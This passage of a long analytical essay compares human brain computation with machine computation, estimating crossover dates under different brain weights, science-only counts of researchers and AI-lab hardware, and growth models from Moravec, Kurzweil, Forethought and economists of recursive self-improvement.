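- Counting only what machines actually compute, if that is a tenth of their capacity, delays the crossover by 2.4 years.
- Switching from 8-bit to 32-bit operations delays it by about three years.

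Even absurdly high brain weights delay the crossover by only a couple of decades at this growth rate. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that the chemical reactions in a human body's cells amount to 10²⁰ to 10²² operations per second. Using 10²¹ per person, a million times the middle weight in the table, moves the date only from 2031 to 2046. This mostly shows the danger of extrapolating exponential growth, which can make up for almost any error if it continues long enough.

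### A flat line, a bend and a steep line

The growth rate of the total is an average of the two growth rates, weighted by each side's share:

growth of total = human share × population growth + machine share × machine growth

While the machine share is tiny, the total grows at about the same rate as the population. Between 1986 and 2007, the world's machine computation grew about 270,000-fold. At a brain weight of 10¹⁵, the combined total grew by only 34 percent over the same period, almost entirely because the population grew. Machines account for about one part in 8,500 of the increase, so the total alone does not reveal the growth in machine computation.

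This is awkward for a measure meant to include both people and machines. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information*, counted only machines, partly because they assumed that humans' biological capacity to process information had stayed fairly constant for decades, or even millennia. A one-third increase in population is close to constant compared with 270,000-fold growth in machines. But in absolute terms, if each brain counts as 10¹⁵, the 1.7 billion people added between 1986 and 2007 supply 8,500 times as much computation as all the machines of 2007.

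The total grows faster near the crossover. With a brain weight of 10¹⁵ and machines growing 2.6-fold a year, the total grows by 3 percent in 2027, 13 percent in 2029, 56 percent in 2031 and 125 percent in 2033. Its growth rate then approaches the machines' 160 percent, and the human term no longer matters. With a brain weight of 10¹⁷, the growth rates follow nearly the same sequence about five years later.

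The weight given to a brain hardly affects how sharp the bend is. For the machine share to rise from 10 to 90 percent, the ratio of machine to human computation must grow 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. At 2.6-fold annual growth, that takes 4.6 years, whether a brain counts as 10¹³ operations per second or 10¹⁷. On a logarithmic chart, the total is a nearly flat line followed by a steep one. Changing the weight raises or lowers the flat line, which changes the date when the two lines meet.

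A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat the bend as evidence that something happened in the world at that date. The number of chips made in 2031 would be the same whatever weight the forecaster chose. The total grows at almost the same rate as the human population before the bend, and at almost the same rate as the number of chips after it. Its growth differs much from both only during the few years around the bend.

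### What published estimates assume

Published estimates usually divide the machine count by a brain weight instead of adding it to the human term. This gives a number of brains, which a reader can compare with the world's population to find the machine share.

AI Impacts wanted to know how many extra minds the world's hardware could run if software used it as efficiently as a brain does. Its projection starts from the hardware of 2015 and uses brain weights of 3 × 10¹³, 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. It assumes that hardware grows by 25 percent a year in most cases and by 86 percent in a fast case. (The caption of its chart has the labels for high and low hardware the wrong way round.)

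Under these assumptions, the crossover date when machines match 7.4 billion brains ranges from 2024, with the lowest brain weight, the most hardware and fast growth, to 2166, with the highest weight, the least hardware and slow growth. At the median weight of 10¹⁸, the crossover comes between 2040 and 2044 with fast growth and between 2085 and 2094 with slow growth.

Whether the 2026 machine count fits either of those growth rates depends on the numerical precision used. Growth of 25 percent a year from 2015 gives 2.3 × 10²¹ to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s in 2026, and growth of 86 percent gives 1.8 × 10²³ to 1.4 × 10²⁴. The count of 10²³ 8-bit operations falls between the two ranges. Converted to 32-bit operations, the count is 5 × 10²¹, which is within the range for 25 percent growth.

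*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* starts from energy. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much power they command, and the paper asks how much machine computation each level of power could support. It multiplies three quantities:

computation = share of power used for computing × total power × operations per joule

The paper puts humanity's total power at 2 × 10¹³ watts and the efficiency of AI hardware in real use at 10¹² FLOP per joule. Multiplying the two and dividing by 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain gives a number of "brain-equivalents". If 1 percent of all power went to AI, machines would have the computing power of 20 million brains.

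The paper later claims that the Earth "already supplies tens of millions of digital brain-equivalents" in 2025, but its own estimate for actual data centres is lower. Data centres used 0.24 percent of the world's energy in 2024, and the paper assumes 5 to 30 percent of their computing was for AI. After subtracting the power for cooling and other overheads, it gets 1.8 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s, or 180,000 to 1.1 million brains at its central weight. Other brain weights widen this to roughly 100,000 to 10 million. The paper's formula gives tens of millions for a world that spends about four times as much of its energy on data centres and uses all of it for AI.

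The paper also calculates the power needed for a crossover. One brain-equivalent for each of 10 billion people requires 10²⁶ FLOP/s. At today's efficiency, that would take five times the world's total energy supply. If hardware became ten times as efficient by 2035, it would take half of the supply, and if it became a hundred times as efficient, 5 percent. The formula does not give a date for the crossover, because it does not specify how much of its energy a civilisation will choose to use for computing.

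*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* is about AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, such as virtual friends with stable personalities and goals of their own. One of its two methods, which it calls fractional capacity, multiplies the world's AI computation by the share that runs such systems, then divides by the computation each one needs:

digital minds = total computation × share used for minds ÷ computation per mind

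Total computation starts at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s in 2025. This is lower than the earlier chip counts, partly because it leaves out chips from previous years. It grows to between 7.8 × 10²² and 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s in 2030, depending on the scenario. The share used for minds ranges from 0.001 to 10 percent.

With 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per mind, the number of minds in 2030 ranges from 780 to 106 million. The assumed share accounts for a factor of 10,000 in this range, and hardware growth for a factor of 14. The result also depends on the computation assumed per mind. In the moderate scenario with a share of 0.01 percent, the brain benchmark gives about 62,000 minds. The report's summary table gives 44 million because it assumes about 700 times less computation per mind, based on a small language model, Llama-2 7B.

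Counting only the share of computation used for minds makes this method unsuitable for tracking technology. It excludes AI that designs chips or proves theorems without any personality, and includes game characters that contribute nothing to research. AI Impacts and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* avoid this problem by estimating what hardware could support, regardless of how its owners use it. Their figures are therefore upper limits, and a reader who takes them as measurements of actual thinking will overestimate the machines' contribution.

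### Reporting the range

The uncertainty in a combined total comes partly from error and partly from the forecaster's choices. The number of chips sold has a true value that better data could reveal. But the forecaster has to choose whether to count 8-bit or 32-bit operations, and whether to count capacity or use, and should state each choice and give a separate total for the alternative. The weight given to brain computation involves both error and choice, since it depends on how neurons work and on what the forecaster wants to measure.

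Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) offers a usable procedure for estimating errors. Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values, draws many random combinations from these ranges, and reports the median result and the range that contains the middle 90 percent of results. It admits that some of the input ranges involve guesswork.

A simplified version of this procedure shows why better hardware data would barely help. Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent sure that the brain weight is within a factor of 100 of 10¹⁵, and 90 percent sure that the machine count is within a factor of 3 of 10²³. A factor of 100 is 2 powers of ten, and a factor of 3 is about 0.48. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, they combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

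√(2² + 0.48²) = 2.06 powers of ten

The ratio of human to machine computation is then uncertain by a factor of about 114 in either direction. A perfect count of the world's machines would reduce that factor only to 100. On these assumptions, there is about a 6 percent chance that machines already supply more than half of the total.

The forecaster should report the median, because the highest values influence the mean too much. With the range assumed here, the mean brain weight is about 5 × 10¹⁶, or 50 times the median, and using it would delay the crossover by about four years at 2.6-fold annual growth. The mean is also far above the median in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*. Its other method, which adds up forecasts for different uses of AI, gives a median of 4.8 million digital minds for 2030 and a mean of 265 million.

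## Counting only computation devoted to scientific work

Most of what brains and computers do has nothing to do with invention. People use their brains to walk, drive and follow the plot of a film, and research takes up the working time of fewer than two people in a thousand. In 2007, according to Naik, supercomputers had 0.03 percent of the world's general-purpose computing capacity, and game consoles had about 800 times as much. Even AI chips mostly do other things. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers of frontier AI had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. In mid-2025, about half of Meta's AI chips were running recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see.

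Including irrelevant computation is a problem because research's share of the total changes. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026) gives 1,141 researchers per million people in 2015 and 1,486 in 2023, so the research part of the human term grew much faster than the population. A science-only total would reflect this growth.

This restriction leaves out people who invent things without having research jobs, such as a mechanic who finds a better way to fit a part. But a forecaster who counts the mechanic's whole brain to include a few such ideas must also count billions of brains that are busy with something else.

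### Bit operations per gram

The blog post *the singularity*, which treats the copying of DNA as computation, measures computation in its own unit, the oklo. One oklo is one bit operation per second per gram of the system performing it. The author has suggested that a planet becomes interesting once it passes 1 oklo, and concedes that the unit has not caught on anywhere.

The Earth has a mass of 6 × 10²⁷ grams, so DNA copying puts it at 50 oklo and all its computers at 0.001. The world's 8.3 billion human brains add 0.14 oklo, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and the post's 100 bit operations per FLOP. Brains and computers together make up only 0.3 percent of the total for all three. According to the post, DNA has been copied on Earth for billions of years, so the planet probably passed 1 oklo long before there were people to invent anything.

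Dividing by mass makes the number harder to interpret, because the result depends on what is counted as part of the system. A 1.4-kilogram brain runs at about 7 × 10¹³ oklo by itself, but contributes only 2 × 10⁻¹¹ oklo if the system is the whole planet.

The post's arithmetic is correct, and copying DNA is a reasonable example of computation. It arguably even invents things, since copying errors and natural selection produced the eye and the wing. But a total that would look the same on a planet of bacteria is no use for forecasting technology. A more useful rule counts an operation only if it is part of someone's attempt to discover or design something new. Applying this rule takes judgement, and people will disagree about many cases.

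### Ten million researchers

Statisticians count researchers in full-time equivalents, so a lecturer who spends half the working year on research counts as half a researcher. In 2023 the world had 1,486 full-time equivalent researchers per million people, or 12 million in a population of about 8.1 billion. The total has grown by 4.4 percent a year since 2015, and if that growth continued, it reached nearly 14 million in 2026.

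Other counts differ. Science|Business reports a UNESCO figure of 8.8 million scientists for 2018, and Forethought uses roughly ten million. The conference slides *How many Researchers are there in the World* (Haak, Ayan and Ginther, 2021) give 14 million full-time equivalents, but 97 million people who do research and development as a primary or secondary part of their job. Both figures can be right, since most of the 97 million may spend only a small part of their time on research and development. Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2023) argue in *How many people in the world do research and development?* for comparing countries by how many people do this work as well as by what they spend on research.

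With a round ten million researchers, a brain weight of 10¹⁵ and a working year of 2,000 hours out of 8,760, the average over the whole year is

10⁷ × 10¹⁵ × (2,000 ÷ 8,760) = 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

Counting only the working hours of ten million researchers makes the human term about 3,600 times smaller than counting everyone alive. A factor of 830 comes from counting fewer people, and the remaining factor of 4.4 comes from leaving out evenings, weekends and sleep. Using 14 million researchers instead would raise the human term to 3.2 × 10²¹.

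Counting only working hours is debatable. A mathematician may solve a problem in the shower, and that time is missing from the statistics. The restriction also treats people more strictly than machines, because an installed chip counts at full speed even when idle. A forecaster who wants to measure both human and machine capacity should count researchers 24 hours a day, which gives 10²² FLOP/s.

### How much of each researcher to count

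A researcher at a desk uses a large part of the brain for seeing, sitting upright and moving a hand. Nobody has measured how much is left for the research, so any fraction would be a guess. If only a tenth of the brain's computation counted, the human contribution to the total would fall tenfold.

If the brain weight is supposed to be the amount of hardware that could replace a researcher, it should depend on how much computation research requires. That would exclude the computation people use to balance on two legs, which a machine doesn't need to prove theorems. The argument for counting the whole brain is that it's consistent with the machine count, which includes a chip's full speed even though some circuits sit idle while it waits for memory. A researcher also needs eyes and hands to read a paper or notice that an experiment looks wrong.

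The human count also depends on which jobs qualify as research. SDSN (2026), a network that tracks countries' progress towards the UN's development goals, uses OECD data that define researchers as professionals who create new knowledge, products, processes, methods or systems, or who manage such projects. This definition includes an engineer who designs a new pump, but excludes one who keeps an old pumping station running and a technician who operates a microscope for someone else's project. Whether to add technicians should depend on what the machine count includes. If it includes the computer that steers a telescope and cleans up the images, the human count should include the person who used to do that by hand.

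Differences in talent are a bigger problem. Researchers vary little in brain size or years of education, but Forethought points out that in some fields an exceptional researcher can be hundreds of times as productive as colleagues. Its example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team for which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. The team had at least 10,000 times as much brain computation as Kasparov under any brain weight.

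Talent affects the growth rate of the human term only if the mix of researchers changes, which it may have. Forethought cites Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that researchers' average ability has declined as the profession has grown, because the most able people choose research first. If so, the 4.4 percent annual growth in headcount overstates the growth of human research effort.

### Supercomputers and AI laboratories

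Supercomputers are the easiest research machines to count. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the summary of a twice-yearly ranking, puts the combined speed of the 500 systems on its June list at 1.87 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, up from 1.50 × 10¹⁹ six months earlier. The ranking uses a test that solves a huge set of equations with 64-bit numbers. In November, TOP500 (2026) reported the same top ten and only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, so the June total is probably still about right.

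To compare these machines with AI chips, a forecaster has to convert from 64-bit numbers to shorter ones, and the conversion rate differs from one machine to another. El Capitan, now second in the ranking, scored 1.7 exaflops (1 exaflops is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) on the standard test and 16.7 on a version that does most of the work at lower precision, which makes it 9.6 times as fast on the second test. LineShine in Shenzhen, which leads on the standard test, is only 3.6 times as fast on the lower-precision one and drops to fourth place, while a SoftBank system built from Nvidia's AI chips is 24.4 times as fast. On a third test, which depends heavily on memory, El Capitan scored 0.017 exaflops, so its highest official score is nearly 1,000 times its lowest.

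Applying El Capitan's speed-up to the whole list gives 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second. This is a generous estimate of scientific computing because the list includes a Microsoft cloud system, two machines belonging to the oil company Eni, and El Capitan, which is used by the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

AI companies have far more computing power than the supercomputers on the TOP500 list. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five developers were using the equivalent of 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because Epoch AI had to guess how their parent companies divide up their chips. Even measured by its speed at 64-bit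 arithmetic, OpenAI's hardware alone would be about five times as fast as the whole TOP500 list combined.

Only part of this computation is research, and the best evidence on the split comes from OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the company spent $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. The $5 billion consists of $3 billion reported as training and about $2 billion that Epoch AI inferred for research. Press reports gave $1 billion for research, but the accounts spread this spending over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure. The reports drew on investor documents from September 2024, so their figures include a forecast for the last quarter.

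Research and development took nearly three quarters of OpenAI's computing in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the share fell to roughly half in 2025. OpenAI's hardware grew about 4.5-fold that year, but if these shares also hold for the hardware in place at the end of each year, its research computing grew only about threefold. Assuming that research computing grew as fast as the hardware would then overestimate it by half.

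If the other four companies also used half their computing for research, the five together devoted 3 million H100-equivalents to it at the end of 2025. If their hardware tripled in 2026, as Epoch AI expects the world's total to do, the figure is now about 9 million, or 1.8 × 10²² operations per second.

Scientists elsewhere also use AI, from chatbots to programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Nobody has published a count of the computation this takes, but a rough estimate is possible for chatbots. OpenAI has about a billion users. If 14 million of them are researchers, and each uses ten times as much computing as an ordinary user, researchers account for 12 percent of the computing the company uses to run models. Applying the same share to all five developers adds about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. The factor of ten is an assumption, and the estimate leaves out universities and drug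 companies that run AI on their own chips.

### Two crossover dates

Machines contribute 2.1 × 10²² operations per second to the science-only total at the end of 2026. Ten million researchers add 2.3 × 10²¹, bringing the total to 2.3 × 10²². Machines supply 90 percent of this total, compared with 1.2 percent of the unrestricted total with the same brain weight.

Restricting the count reduces the human term by a factor of 3,600 but the machine term by only about 5, so the crossover comes much earlier. At the end of 2024, the five developers probably had between a fifth and a third of the hardware they had a year later. If three quarters of it was used for research, they would have had 2 to 3 × 10²¹ operations per second, about as much as the human researchers. The table compares the two crossover dates, assuming that machine computation grows 2.6-fold a year from 2026 on.

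| Brain weight | Human term, researchers only | Crossover, all people and machines | Crossover, science-only total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2026 | 2023 or earlier |
| 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 2031 | around the end of 2024 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.3 × 10²³ | 2036 | 2029 |

Counting only scientific computation moves the date by six or seven years, which is further than a tenfold error in the brain weight would move it. The choices within the science-only total matter less. Counting researchers around the clock delays the middle date to about spring 2026, and converting machine computation to 32-bit operations delays it to 2027.

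If the middle row is taken literally, machines have done most of the world's scientific computing for two years. Even if that is true, it doesn't mean they have done most of the scientific thinking. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models it released. The rest went into trial runs, artificial training data and basic research. A trial run is usually an experiment that a person designed to learn something, so its operations are more like the running of laboratory equipment than like thought.

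A stricter total would count a machine's computation only when it does work that a researcher would otherwise do by thinking, such as writing an analysis program or checking a proof. Of the amounts above, only the 2 × 10²¹ for researchers who use AI models clearly qualifies. That is close to the human term at a brain weight of 10¹⁵, so the crossover would fall at about the end of 2026. The two terms are close only because of the assumed factor of ten, however, and the companies' own researchers also use AI agents, whose computation is an unknown part of the research budget. Separating thinking from experiments changes the machine term about tenfold, but no company publishes the figures needed to do it properly.

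### Gamers, phones and training runs

Some computation is hard to classify because it supports science indirectly. Playing video games doesn't belong in a science-only total, but Nvidia could afford to develop its graphics chips because millions of people wanted better-looking games. In 2012 researchers used two graphics cards made for gamers to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom. More than half of the supercomputers on the June TOP500 list now use accelerators, most of them from Nvidia or AMD.

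The gamers contributed money, as taxpayers do to a university, and nobody would add taxpayers' brains to the total for that reason. The sensible rule is to count a graphics card from the day someone uses it for research. But in 2011 a science-only series would have given no indication of how much hardware researchers were about to start using. A forecaster can keep a separate series for installed capacity that research could take over, which would include gaming cards but not chips that can only mine bitcoin.

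Scientists' phones are an easier case because they barely affect the total. If 14 million researchers each own a phone that performs 10¹³ operations per second, the phones have a combined capacity of 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, less than 1 percent of the machine term. Researchers use a small part of that capacity, and mostly for things other than research. As with people, the count would include only the share of time spent on research.

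Training runs are both research and product development. Epoch AI estimates that the run that produced GPT-4.5 probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. It gave OpenAI a model to sell and taught it how a model of that size behaves. Epoch AI similarly notes that the research behind GPT-5 probably informs GPT-6. The official definition of a researcher already covers people who create new products, so it is more consistent to count training and exclude the everyday running of the finished model. The choice has little effect on the total, since removing the final runs would have reduced OpenAI's research computing in 2024 by 10 percent, equivalent to about six weeks of growth.

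### Research effort instead of operations

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also count only research, but they measure AI research effort in equivalent remote researchers instead of operations. AI reaches parity when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. Using remote researchers as the unit limits the comparison to thinking and leaves out hands-on laboratory work.

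Some estimates weight computation by ability because the same hardware does more each year. In late 2022, running GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens. By early 2025, a small model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, cost about $0.04. Counting operations alone would not capture this 500-fold improvement. Forethought estimates that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, mostly from such gains, which contribute about tenfold, and otherwise from additional hardware. For human researchers, it estimates growth of 4 percent a year, slightly below the UN's 4.4 percent.

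The 25-fold rate assumes that companies use every improvement to run more copies of equally capable AI. Forethought considers this conservative, since fewer, smarter researchers are often worth more. Anthropic has informally estimated a further threefold gain from improvements made after a model's initial training, and including it would raise the rate to 75-fold. Over the next decade, Forethought expects average growth of at least 12-fold a year if AI doesn't speed up its own development, and 50-fold if it does.

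With growth this fast, the starting level hardly matters. Forethought imagines a population of 100,000 AI systems, each equal to an expert researcher. If that population grew 25-fold a year, it would match ten million human researchers after 17 months and the whole human population after three and a half years. A tenfold error in the starting level would move either date by less than nine months, compared with 2.5 years if only the hardware grew. The dates therefore depend mostly on the growth rate, and above all on the tenfold gain in efficiency.

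That gain is the least reliable number in the calculation. It comes from the price of passing an exam, and a small model that passes the exam may not be able to plan an experiment. Prices also include profit margins, which can shrink without any improvement in software. Forethought supports the figure with a theoretical argument about how gains in training carry over to running models, but acknowledges "room for disagreement" about whether research effort grows in step with the number of AI researchers.

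Forethought's headline comparison, that AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort, also depends on how one compares growth rates. The 600 is the ratio of their annual growth rates, 2,400 percent and 4 percent. Measured by doubling time, which is about 11 weeks for AI and nearly 18 years for people, the ratio is 82. The choice of measure affects Forethought's claim that total research effort would still grow far more rapidly than before if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. Dividing 2,400 percent by 100 leaves growth of 24 percent a year, well above the human rate. But if each doubling took 100 times as long, AI effort would grow by only about 3 percent a year, more slowly than the human research workforce.

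Most objections to the argument concern what extra effort achieves. When many researchers work at the same time, they duplicate one another's work, much as Hal Finney expected. Some experiments take just as long however many researchers there are, and laboratories need equipment as well as ideas. Forethought accepts all of this but replies that overall progress is an average across fields, so slow drug trials don't hold back mathematics or software. This is a fair answer for fields that can advance by reasoning and simulation alone, but much of the technology people would notice, such as new medicines and materials, comes from fields that can't.

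The definition causes a further difficulty, as one of Forethought's own examples shows. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Forethought estimates that laboratories using experimental methods would have needed 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. At 2,000 hours per person, that is a year's work for 150 million researchers, 15 times as many as Forethought counts worldwide. If that counted as AlphaFold's research effort, AI would have passed parity years ago through this program alone.

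Forethought doesn't draw this conclusion, and it notes that AlphaFold's predictions leave out details that experiments reveal. Nobody would have paid 150 million people to work out those structures, because most are worth far less than the labour would have cost. A sensible figure for AlphaFold's effort has to reflect how much its predictions advanced biology. But then a forecaster can't use that effort to predict progress, because measuring it requires already knowing how much progress the AI caused. The number of operations AlphaFold used is a poor guide to its value, but it was available before anyone had examined the predicted structures.

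## From an amount of computation to a rate of progress

A forecaster needs a rule to convert total human and machine computation into a rate of progress. The simplest rule is that new knowledge appears at a rate proportional to this total. But new knowledge also improves the machines, which raises the total. The strength of this feedback determines whether progress stays steady, speeds up or goes to infinity.

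### Moravec's three cases

Moravec worked through such a rule in 1999. He used W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of its computers, and assumed that each extra unit of knowledge multiplies the speed by the same factor:

V = exp(W)

Here exp(W) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power W. Moravec chose units that make all other constants disappear. Independent innovations are multiplied because each boosts the effect of the others. Suppose one discovery halves the computation needed to sort a list, a better processor design gets twice as much computation from the same number of gates, and a new type of circuit fits twice as many gates into the same space. Together they make the computer eight times as fast at sorting.

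If people do all the research at a steady pace, knowledge grows by one unit per unit of time:

dW/dt = 1

Then W = t and V = exp(t), which is Moore's law.

If computers do all the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

dW/dt = V

Because V = exp(W), this gives dV/dt = V². The proportional growth rate of V is then V itself, so V grows hyperbolically, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, V becomes infinite two years after the start. Moravec's solution is V = −1/t, where t = 0 is the time at which V becomes infinite.

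He thought a mixture of the two was the most realistic case. People keep working at a steady pace, and computers add to their effort:

dW/dt = 1 + V

The right side is the combined total, in units where all human computation equals 1, and V is the ratio of machine to human computation. Moravec's solution is

V = 1 ÷ (exp(−t) − 1)

This also becomes infinite at t = 0. To find the time remaining, set V to its starting value V₀ and solve for −t:

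time remaining = ln(1 + 1/V₀)

The unit of time is how long people working alone would take to make computers e times as fast. If people alone would double the speed every two years, one unit is 2 ÷ ln 2, or about 2.9 years. The model then reaches infinity after about 13 years if V₀ is 1 percent, and after about 27 years if V₀ is 0.01 percent. When V₀ is small, each tenfold reduction in it adds nearly seven years.

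For most of that time, progress looks normal. V grows at 1 + V times the Moore's law rate, so when machines contribute a tenth as much as people, computers improve only 10 percent faster than under Moore's law, even though V will reach infinity in seven years. By the time machines contribute as much as people, V is two years from infinity.

The counts from the previous sections give very different values of V₀:

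| Count at the end of 2026 | V₀ | Years until V becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, brain weight 10¹⁷ | 0.012% | 26 |
| Everyone, brain weight 10¹⁵ | 1.2% | 13 |
| Everyone, brain weight 10¹³ | 120% | 1.7 |
| Researchers only, brain weight 10¹⁵ | 900% | 0.3 |

These dates follow from the equations and are not forecasts. With the same brain weight, counting only researchers instead of everyone moves the date of infinite speed from late 2039 to spring 2027, and no real computer will be infinitely fast on either date. The model assumes that every operation is research and that each discovery speeds up all computers at once. It also leaves out spending, although higher spending produced much of the recent growth in AI chips. Replacing the two-year doubling time with the current 8.7 months for AI chip capacity would cut the 13 years to less than five, but it would attribute growth that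 came from spending to knowledge.

### How much feedback it takes

Moravec himself called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a growing body of knowledge may take more and more computation. He tried weaker links between knowledge and speed to see whether W would still become infinite in a finite time. It did with V = exp(√W), in which each new unit of knowledge raises speed by a smaller percentage than the last. With V = W, growth was only exponential. With V = W², the solution was W = tan(t), which is infinite at t = π/2. Moravec justified the square by supposing that knowledge increases both the power of each computer and the number of computers.

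Knowledge grows so differently under V = W and V = W² because the time needed for each new unit shrinks at different rates. If V = W, successive units take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their total grows without limit, so knowledge never reaches infinity. If V = W², they take roughly 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Their total stays below 2, so infinitely many units fit into a finite time.

The 1999 equations left open what happens between W and W². Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, settled this with a single quantity x that drives its own growth:

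dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), which gives x = (n ÷ (n − t))ⁿ

The solution becomes infinite at t = n, where n is 1 for an exponent of 2, 10 for an exponent of 1.1, and 100 for an exponent of 1.01. Any exponent above 1 makes x infinite in a finite time, and x grows exponentially forever only if the exponent is exactly 1.

Some of these cases are too similar to distinguish with any realistic data. With an exponent of 1.01, the growth rate rises by only 7 percent while x grows a thousandfold. If x initially grows at a rate that would double it every two years, it reaches infinity in about 290 years. With an exponent of 1.1, the growth rate doubles over the same thousandfold increase, and x reaches infinity in 29 years from the same starting rate.

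Moravec also found growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + ln x) has the solution x = exp(exp(t) − 1), a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. If the term (1 + ln x) is squared, x does become infinite, at t = 1.

### Kurzweil's version

Kurzweil used the same two quantities in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, but assumed that computing power is simply proportional to knowledge:

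V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

The c's are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t), which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil called the assumption conservative because innovations multiply each other's effects, the same reason that led Moravec to his exponential. People don't appear in his equations, but adding a constant human contribution would not change the long-run result.

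He then let the resources that the world spends on computing grow exponentially too, as N = c₃ exp(c₄t), and made new knowledge proportional to N × V:

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) × W

Dividing by W and integrating gives

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃ ÷ c₄) × (exp(c₄t) − 1)]

Kurzweil's equations also give double exponential growth, but the acceleration comes from spending, which he assumes grows, whereas in Moravec's model knowledge speeds up its own growth. If spending levelled off, Kurzweil's equations would give ordinary exponential growth.

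Kurzweil knew that slightly different equations, such as dW/dt = W², lead to infinity. He rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because his data on past computers matched a double exponential. The resource argument rules out infinity itself, but progress could still follow Moravec's curve until resources run short, which could be long after the period a forecaster cares about.

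The table starts three of these rules from the same point, with computing power that doubles in the first year.

| Rule | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, machines only | 2 | infinite | no value |
| Kurzweil, constant spending | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Kurzweil, spending grows 20 percent a year | 2 | 4.6 | 65 million |

A forecaster who counted every computer perfectly at the start and end of the first year could not choose between the rows.

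### Whether each gain pays for the next

Economists describe the feedback with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much faster new improvements arrive when the technology is 1 percent better. If they arrive less than 1 percent faster, the growth rate falls toward zero. If they arrive exactly 1 percent faster, growth is exponential, and if they arrive more than 1 percent faster, the growth rate rises on its own. The exponent in Moravec's 2003 equation is this elasticity.

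In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1 when the number of researchers stays constant, because the easiest discoveries come first. Steady progress has therefore required more and more research. AI may differ because it adds a second loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps it find even better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities of its steps.

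Their rough calculation assumes that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both tripled each year, so a 1 percent increase in effort eventually yields a 1 percent gain in efficiency. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. On this scale, the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5. The loop sustains itself if

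1 × 6.5 × gain in research productivity per index point > 1

For the acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of about 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents, based on what AI engineers report. Multiplying 6.5 by 0.09 gives about 0.6, which is below the required 1, although they think the feedback loop has been getting stronger. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

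Passing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of growth that end when the process AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck. They also point out that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else, in which case progress would accelerate only in AI research.

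### Testing the plus sign

All of Moravec's equations with people in them use 1 + V, so they share simple addition's assumption of an infinite elasticity of substitution. The standard way to relax it is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. With equal weights, it is

effort = [½ × peopleᵖ + ½ × machinesᵖ]^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. As σ approaches infinity, p approaches 1 and the formula becomes a plain average, which means that people and machines add. At σ = 1 it becomes the square root of people × machines, the case in which the machines' share of costs stays constant. Below 1, people and machines are complements, and the scarcer one holds back the other.

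Set people, machines and effort all to 1, and then multiply the machines by 1,000:

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 1,000 times as many machines | Limit with unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (simple addition) | 500 | none |
| 2 | 266 | none |
| 1 | 32 | none |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

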